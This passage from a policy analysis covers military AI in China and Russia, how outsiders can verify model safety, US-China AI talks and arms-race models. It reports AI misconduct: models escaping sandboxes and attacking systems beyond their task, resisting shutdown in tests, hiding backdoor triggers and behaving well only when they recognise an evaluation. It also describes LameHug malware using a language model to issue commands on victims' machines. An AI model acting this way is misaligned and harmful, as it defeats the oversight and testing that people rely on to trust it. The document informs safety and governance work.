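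In a conference paper, proponents of wide deployment recommend three safeguards: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Federated verification presumably means that several sites check a model without pooling their data. Watermarks help trace leaks, and authentication keeps out unauthorised users. These measures address theft and tampering, and only verification might catch a model that assigns targets too aggressively. Nothing indicates that the PLA has made any of them compulsory.

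The PLA's general rules for testing equipment took effect in February 2022. New equipment goes through performance tests, operational trials in conditions close to combat, and further assessment after it enters service. The rules probably cover a missile with a target-recognition program, but it is much less clear whether they cover an AI assistant that a unit buys as software and installs on its own network.

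These writings are more believable than the PLA's reports of success. Recorded Future (2025) warns that organisations developing or selling military generative AI have an incentive to exaggerate its effectiveness and play down its faults. An author who reports over-aggressive targeting has no such incentive, although an author seeking funding for testing might overstate the problem.

### Russian doctrine and captured drones

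Russia's defence ministry announced a department for AI development in August 2022. The ministry also has ERA, a technology park on the Black Sea that opened in 2018 and works partly on AI. In November 2025, Russia formed a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. None of these bodies has published anything comparable to a Chinese developer's account of safety training.

Russia has stated its doctrine in papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, including a 2022 outline of the defence ministry's plans for AI weapons. It accepts that people should control such weapons and lists ways to do so, such as making systems reliable, restricting the types of target, limiting the time and area of use, and keeping the ability to intervene or switch a weapon off. But it insists that each state choose its own methods. It rejects "meaningful human control", a standard many other states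 favour, as a political term.

A weapon could satisfy this doctrine without a person approving each strike. For example, an officer could send a drone to a ten-kilometre square for 20 minutes and let it attack any vehicle it recognises as a tank. The officer controls the place, time and kind of target, but the drone selects which vehicles to attack.

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. The drone contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor and apparently navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian specialists have also found Nvidia processors in the Lancet attack drone and in some versions of the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed.

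The hardware shows only that a drone can analyse video on board. The drone might use this to follow a target an operator has chosen, to find its way without satellite navigation, or to pick a target itself. Investigators would need the software, and ideally recordings of several attacks, to tell which it does. Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as dangerous and dependent on Western parts. The V2U is good evidence that Russia is pursuing autonomous target selection, but weaker evidence of how often its forces use it.

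The malicious software LameHug is a clearer case of a language model in live use. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported it in July 2025 and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands it received on the victim's machine. The requests were for ordinary steps, such as listing system information and copying documents, so training the model to refuse openly malicious requests would probably not have blocked them.

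### What the two governments have promised

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for keeping weapon systems under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI. It also calls for quality control and ways to respond to risks, and reaffirms China's commitment to avoiding an AI arms race, according to a summary in AI Safety in China. The summary does not mention pass marks or inspections.

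In an earlier paper, China told the UN talks in 2022 that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable if it is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, can't be terminated, kills indiscriminately and evolves by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban based on this definition would be narrow, because a weapon apparently has to have all five features. It would not cover a drone that selects and attacks people on its own but can be switched off.

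The most specific promise concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't a treaty, includes no means of checking compliance and doesn't cover Russia. It also doesn't rule out AI in early warning. If a program reports an incoming attack and a president has six minutes to respond, a person still decides, but the decision depends heavily on whether the program is right.

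The two states have taken different positions on broader texts, with Russia the more consistent opponent.

| Text | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action from the summit in The Hague, February 2023 | endorsed | not invited |
| US-led declaration on responsible military AI, 2023 | not endorsed | not endorsed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | abstained | against |
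| Blueprint from the Seoul summit, September 2024 | not endorsed | not invited |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | in favour | against |
| Principles from the summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | not endorsed | not endorsed |

UN talks in November 2026 ended with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States also opposed stronger terms, and the agreement does not settle whether any rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States didn't sign the A Coruña principles either. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a country's weapons are less reliable than its rivals'.

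### Reliability against secrecy and haste

Armies have a strong reason to want AI they can control. A commander gains nothing from a system that attacks his own ships or ignores an order to stop, and he may suffer the consequences sooner than a software company would. The PLA's complaints about DeepSeek, its equipment tests and its precise requirements for cameras fit this argument. The argument applies best to faults that show up quickly and embarrass someone, and less well to a model that behaves properly in trials because it recognises them as trials.

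Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Such deadlines would be alarmingly short for a missile but are normal for a prototype, and an army that tries many prototypes may discard many bad ones. The short deadlines are therefore only weak evidence that China fields untested weapons.

Russia's war creates much more pressure to put a weapon's effectiveness ahead of careful control. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 70 of every 100 attack drones, and all 70 miss. New software lets 35 of them find their targets but sends another five into something else, perhaps a civilian lorry. A commander who needs those 35 hits may accept the five errors, especially if he faces no consequences for hitting the lorry. The V2U suggests that Russia is moving in that direction.

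Secrecy also makes it harder to fix faults in military language models. DeepSeek improved V4 Pro's safety considerably between April and August 2026, but a copy on an isolated military network doesn't improve unless someone installs the new version and repeats any military retraining. The unit using it may also be unable to report a fault to DeepSeek without revealing what it was using the model for. Isolation protects the network from outside attackers and limits what a misbehaving agent can reach. These protections are weaker for a system like the proposed drone controller, which has to send orders to vehicles outside the network.

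## What outsiders can and cannot verify

Outsiders can measure fairly well how a published model behaves, but they can seldom establish why. Most of the evidence about whether a developer trained its model for safety is in company records that foreigners can't request. Researchers have worked out ways for rival states to check each other's claims, although most are still prototypes or plans. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither promise lets one side see how the other trains its models.

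### What each kind of access can establish

If a Chinese developer claims that it trained its model to refuse help with attacks on power grids, the easiest evidence to get is a document such as DeepSeek's safety report on R1. Anyone can download R1, attack it and check the failure rates that DeepSeek reported, but only DeepSeek knows whether it labelled answers to 106,000 prompts, as it claims. A dishonest developer could therefore invent details of its training. It could also leave out bad results, which is safer than lying because it gives outsiders no false claim to refute.

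Testers learn more by putting the grid request to the developer's chatbot or programming interface, because they see what a customer would have received that day, including the effect of any filters. But a dishonest developer could recognise the accounts of well-known testers and give them a more cautious model. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Testers can open accounts under other names, but the developer could still replace the model the next day.

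A tester who downloads a model's weights has a fixed copy and can question it without filters and without the developer knowing. If the developer has also published the base model, the tester can measure what post-training changed. If the base model gives attack instructions in 90 of 100 attempts and the finished model in 10, post-training clearly taught the model to refuse, although it may have learned the refusals from another company's model through distillation.

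Public weights also let outsiders check whether a service is running the model it claims to run. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial APIs for Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave measurably different answers, perhaps because the companies running them had compressed the model to save money.

A dishonest developer can still hide a trigger in published weights. In a 2024 study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester who never tries the right trigger sees a well-behaved model, and nobody can yet reliably find triggers by examining the weights.

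In 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found a milder effect in a downloaded copy of R1, which wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of ordinary tests but in about 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could detect this pattern by testing the weights but could not determine its cause from them. It thought an accidental side effect of political training more likely than sabotage.

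Training records could explain why a model behaves as it does. They would show which example answers the developer used, where it got them and what it rewarded. Chinese regulators can demand much of this information under the 2023 Measures, but foreign testers can't. A dishonest developer could edit the records before handing them over, or hand over accurate records and then train the model a little more, which might cost very little.

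Inspectors on site can choose records themselves, question engineers separately and ask to see models the company uses only internally. But they can inspect only the sites they know about, and engineers may be afraid to talk. Chinese employees who discuss company files with foreign inspectors could get into trouble under laws on state secrets and espionage, and American employees usually have confidentiality agreements.

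### Where Chinese models are easier to examine

Anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without filters, retrain it and study its internal activity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow only outsiders they choose to do this with their flagship models, if they allow it at all. Outsiders are therefore better able to check Chinese open models, although the three American companies publish many more test results for their flagship models than Chinese developers do for theirs.

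This advantage is shrinking for the strongest Chinese models, because MiniMax M4 and Qwen4-Max are closed. It has never applied to models that a company keeps for its own engineers, or to military models, even those built from public weights. If a PLA contractor downloads DeepSeek and modifies it, CAISI can test only the original.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent versions of the grid request, and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

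p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. For 300 clean runs, the upper limit is therefore 1 percent.

If a model fails 1 percent of the time, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one useful answer. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need three million runs without a failure. That is feasible with short questions, but hardly with agent tasks that take hours.

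The formula also requires the trials to be independent. If the 300 requests are ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the model treats every wording of an idea alike, the testers have only ten trials and the upper limit is about 26 percent.

More trials can't correct for evaluation awareness, because the calculation works only if test behaviour is representative of behaviour in use. Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 recognised 60 percent of tests. If a model with that recognition rate always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 120 of the 300 runs show how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to 2.5 percent. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, three informative runs remain and the limit is 63 percent. If it recognises all of them, even a million clean runs set no limit on its failure rate in use.

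Testers usually can't calculate the corrected limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dishonest developer could encourage this by training on the published scenarios until the model behaves perfectly in them.

Open weights partly solve this problem. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised an evaluation. They then altered its internal activity so that it treated tests as real use, and the hidden behaviour reappeared. They knew the method had worked because they had trained the behaviour in themselves. Testers of Kimi K3 wouldn't know beforehand whether it had any hidden behaviour to find, so they couldn't check the method's results in the same way.

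Tests based on real conversations would also be harder for a model to recognise. But generally only the developer has those conversations, so this remedy is less useful to outside testers than to the developer, which has the most to hide.

### Ways for rivals to check each other

A company won't give its secret weights to a rival state, which won't trust the company's description of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how states could locate each other's AI computers, confirm that known computers aren't running a large training job, and check that model evaluation results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers more than 20 mechanisms in six layers. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers.

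Several layers are meant to make cheating harder even if each one is unreliable. If each of the six layers independently caught half of all violations, less than 2 percent would escape them all. But the layers may not be independent, because a state that controls the building, the technicians and the police could interfere with several at once.

Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, measure their power use and watch the traffic between them. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). If 10,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would finish in under ten days. A hidden data centre with that many chips could therefore train such a model between two monthly inspections.

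This kind of monitoring is much better for checking limits on model size than for checking claims about safety. Post-training takes far less computing power than pre-training, and removing refusals takes even less, so inspectors looking for large computing jobs would miss both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the amount of pre-training as a proxy because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to specify a better target.

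**Records tied to a training run.** At intervals during training, the developer saves the weights and deposits a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It also deposits hashes of the training data. An inspector later picks intervals at random, repeats the training for each one from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the copy saved at its end. If the developer faked 1 percent of the intervals, checking 300 would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one.

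This method comes closest to showing whether a developer trained its model for safety. Because post-training is relatively short, an inspector might be able to repeat all of it. The results won't match exactly, because chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals. The inspector has to allow some discrepancy, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within it.

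The inspector must also confirm that the final saved copy is the model people use. Anyone can do this for an open model by comparing the download's fingerprint with that of the saved copy, but for a closed model somebody has to check the developer's servers.

**Evaluation inside secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read. The developer sends in its weights and the tester sends in its questions, both encrypted. The processor returns the scores with a signed statement of which model and test it ran. This keeps the weights secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train on them.

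In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype using secure processors and ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 in it. That October, other researchers extracted secret keys from such processors by attaching less than $1,000 of equipment to the memory. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has in its own data centre, so the two sides would need sealed machines or a site that neither controls. Secure hardware would prove that the test took place as described, but the model could still recognise it as a test.

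Each country's institute could test its own developers' models, and the other country could accept the results. The United States and China already recognise some of each other's aircraft certification work. A dishonest state could instruct its institute to test a national champion leniently, so both sides would need a way to compare standards.

CAISI and CAICT could start by testing a model that both can download. If they each put the same 300 requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and CAISI counted 30 harmful answers while CAICT counted 12, they could go through the other 18 together to find out whether they had used different settings or judged the same answers differently. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore, which were on good terms, found in a 2024 exercise that small differences in method could change the results.

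The table shows how far each proposal has come.

| Proposal | What works now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of known data centres | counting chips and checking power use, if inspectors can enter | agreement to admit a rival's inspectors, and a sure way to find hidden sites |
| Sensors on or beside AI chips | designs and partial tests | a full system that withstands a state trying to fool it |
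| Repeating recorded training | tests on small language models | a frontier model's complete post-training |
| Evaluation in secure hardware | a prototype with an open model | protection against the machine's owner |
| Mutual recognition | joint exercises among friendly governments | any exercise between China and the United States |

Researchers have yet to build many of the devices described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, let alone test them against skilled attackers. But physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to enter the building, bring their own computers and interview staff don't have to wait for a tamper-proof sensor. The main obstacle at present is therefore political, because neither government has offered the other anything like that access.

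### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). On 24 September, the Chinese commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

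The leaders met again in Washington that week. Both governments then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used the ordinary term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which give the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

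It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the meeting on 19 November Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no session of the dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which covers Bessent's remarks after the trip, doesn't mention one either. An opinion article in Caixin on 24 November still described the exchange as set for that month.

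Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent reported one result from Shenzhen, an agreement that a person must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. This extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to conventional ones. Neither included a way to check compliance.

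### What the incident channel could reveal

A government receiving an alert would learn only what the sending government chose to share. The sending government would first have to learn of the incident from the company. The September announcement doesn't make clear whether Beijing would have had to report M4's attack on MiniMax's own systems, or Washington would have had to report the American models that hacked outside organisations.

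*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists the details that negotiators still had to work out after September, including which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that stays silent. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. A person involved on the Chinese side said there had been too little time in September to settle the specifics, which would have to wait until November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

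California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is reasonable for an investigation but far too long if an agent is copying itself onto computers in another country.

The channel could still be useful without verifying anything. If an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for talking regularly before an emergency, since officials who have never spoken to each other have little reason to believe such a call.

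In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the next round should deal with what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Abiri sees American policy as an obstacle. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

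### Who could test models together

Both governments may accept sharing test methods, which is a more modest step than regulation. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange he described would not give either side access to the other's models.

CAISI is an obvious candidate to run joint tests on the American side, but China has no single equivalent. The CnAISDA network has no legal powers, though engineers at two of its members, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models. The Cyberspace Administration can demand access to a company's chatbot, but its experience is mainly in content control. A serious joint test of an unreleased Chinese model would probably need both the Cyberspace Administration's legal power and engineers from CAICT or the Shanghai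 AI Laboratory.

Even institutes willing to exchange tests would withhold some. A good test of whether a model helps with attacks on a power grid includes details of how to attack one, and it reveals which weaknesses the testers know about. Neither country would want to send its hardest cyber tests to a rival, and developers in either country could train their models on the tests it received. Tests for shutdown resistance are a better place to start because they require no dangerous knowledge. Both countries would also learn from them, since models from both have failed such tests.

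Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that Beijing was willing to continue bilateral talks with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN forum would include more countries, but it would also give Russia a chance to weaken the terms, as it did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

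### What Russia's absence means

Russia isn't part of the US-China dialogue or the incident channel. Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Bengio and colleagues' list of countries that nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report includes China and Ukraine but not Russia. The United States isn't on the list either, so a country's absence is weak evidence of indifference to safety.

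Russia's absence does limited harm at present for frontier models, because Sber and Yandex are well behind the leaders and tests of Qwen provide some information about the Russian models built on it. An American-Chinese agreement on testing before release would also affect what Russian companies can download.

The gap is more serious for military and cyber uses, which don't require a frontier model. If a Russian program like LameHug, which got its commands from Qwen through an American website, spread out of control, the Chinese developer and the American host might learn of it before the Russian government admitted anything. The American and Chinese governments could warn each other through their new channel, but neither could use it to ask Russia what the program was supposed to do.

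## What the evidence means for arms-race arguments

Many Americans who worry about AI argue that their country shouldn't slow down, because Chinese developers would carry on and take less care. The evidence on safety training is relevant to only one part of this argument, the claim that Chinese developers neglect safety. It supports that claim fairly well for misuse but much less well for loss of control, the main danger behind most calls for a slowdown. The size of the American lead, and how much a lead helps, may matter more to the argument than how Chinese developers train their models.

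### The argument and its premises

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes the version of the arms-race argument he often hears. In this version, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Many of the people who made this argument to Thompson also said they weren't China experts, so he consulted a dozen specialists on China and AI.

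The argument needs three premises that its supporters often leave unstated:

- **Neglect:** Chinese developers take less care than American ones, so a very powerful Chinese system would be more dangerous.
- **Overtaking:** if American developers slow down, a Chinese one will build such a system first.
- **Decisive advantage:** whoever builds it first gains a lead that nobody else can reverse.

Outside tests support the premise that rival developers neglect safety when it comes to misuse, but they show no clear safety gap between Chinese and American models working as agents. A system that escaped human control would be acting as an agent, so the arms-race argument can't assume that an American system would be safer in this respect.

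Safety tests can't show whether China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. That is plausible if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation. *America First*, an essay on Substack, goes further and asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If Chinese models are about eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in the spring, the United States would probably keep its lead after a two-month delay but not after a two-year halt.

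Safety tests are even less able to settle the decisive-advantage premise. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in models would become military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances also determine a country's power. Bauschard adds that if AI became strong enough to outweigh all of them, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

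### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

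A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and a hostility of 0.5, and both know these numbers. The leader picks a safety level s. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below s − 0.3, so winning is worth about s − 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s to it. These values are equal when s is 0.6. If s is higher, the follower does better by cutting its own safety and overtaking the leader, so the leader settles at 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent.

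The leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by the hostility, capped at 1. If hostility rises to 1 while the gap stays at 0.3, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster rises to 70 percent. If hostility instead stays at 0.5 and the gap widens to 0.5, safety reaches its maximum of 1.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability lies between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of 1/(en), capped at 1, where e is the level of hostility between teams. At the greatest hostility (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

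Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams at the greatest hostility, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners. By this logic, public rankings of American and Chinese models could make the race more dangerous by showing developers how close it is.

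### Why beliefs about a rival matter

Knowing how cautious a rival is differs from knowing how capable it is, and overestimating or underestimating its caution can do harm. In the two-team example, suppose the follower chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.3. A leader who knows this can choose a safety level just under 0.6 and still win.

Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that the follower takes no precautions. The leader expects a rival score of 0.6, so it cuts its own safety to just under 0.3. The risk of disaster rises from 40 to 70 percent, although the follower has changed nothing.

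Excessive trust is just as bad in this example. If the leader believes that the follower is completely safe, it also chooses complete safety and scores −0.1. The follower wins with a score of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is again 70 percent.

Some Chinese engineers reason about American companies the way many Americans reason about China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu writes that if he slacked off or obstructed training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. Liu is one engineer, but his post spread widely in China.

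Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither side needs to trust the other. The model supports this. If both developers in the example chose complete safety, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it gets from letting the leader win. That incentive might lead it to break even a sincere promise to be careful.

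### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that there is a single finish line and that only the winner matters, so it can't serve as evidence for the decisive-advantage premise. In reality, companies release new AI models every few weeks, and a model that isn't in the lead can still cause a disaster. MiniMax's M4 was well behind the best American models when it broke out of its sandbox.

In the arms-race model, safety work always slows a team down, but some real safety work, such as stopping agents from cheating in training, makes a product better. Followers in the model also can't learn from leaders, whereas Chinese developers can copy both the abilities and the refusals of American AI models. Hostility between teams is also fixed in the model, so nothing a team does can make its rival more or less afraid.

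The teams can't make binding agreements either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let them escape the race to the bottom, and they recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. In 2026, people argued publicly and at length about which of these is realistic for the United States and China.

### The American debate about slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who went further. One, Alex Zhao, compared the race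 to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). This bears on the neglect premise because, if the leading American companies don't know how to control much stronger systems, winning the race would protect Americans less than the argument assumes.

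In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

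Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, which outsiders can't do at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

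Amodei rejects a halt by the United States alone, mainly because, as his September essay argues, the technology may end up in the hands of authoritarian powers if careful developers don't build it. On 6 December he wrote that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that any freeze would have to be verifiable. Amodei also doubts that an agreed halt would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists measures he prefers, including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation.

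Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. A leading company does have an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it gives us little reason to dismiss the danger, since Anthropic is also letting in evaluators who could embarrass it.

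Donald Trump has resisted restraint mainly by arguing that regulation could hamper innovation. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Trump seems willing to accept specific limits that both countries share, though so far these have included little beyond keeping people involved in military decisions.

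### How Chinese officials and experts see the danger

China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The state-run Global Times interviewed three Chinese researchers. One, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

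The race model gives some support to Xiang's complaint. A wider gap lets the leader be more careful, but measures that widen it may also increase hostility. If the gap in the example grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while hostility rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to slow China's progress unless both sides agree to limits.

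*AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has also dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering". In the same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. He worried most that deepfakes and influence campaigns could ruin social stability, and then about cyber threats, but didn't mention human extinction.

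Some people in the Chinese industry think these dangers mostly apply to models more advanced than theirs. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face such risks and said its developers "may need to speed up". M4's attack on MiniMax's own systems suggests that at least one Chinese developer has already faced them.

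Xi Jinping has taken the subject more seriously in public than Chen did. In July 2026 he gave the main speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and mentioned "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically. She thinks it could indicate growing worry about unpredictable behaviour. But she is unsure whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

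Four months later, in mid-November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers it the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay doesn't call for slowing down AI development.

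Chinese companies are pursuing AI that improves itself, the kind of progress that alarms Amodei. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI with general human-level abilities, but not AI far beyond them. If so, their leaders could be sincere about safety and still see no reason to slow down.

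### Sincere or tactical

China used the Shanghai conference to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in the city. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China regards it as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She won't believe it is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins. But she doesn't treat the talk of safety as empty, because she expects Xi's attention to regulation to bring more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish.

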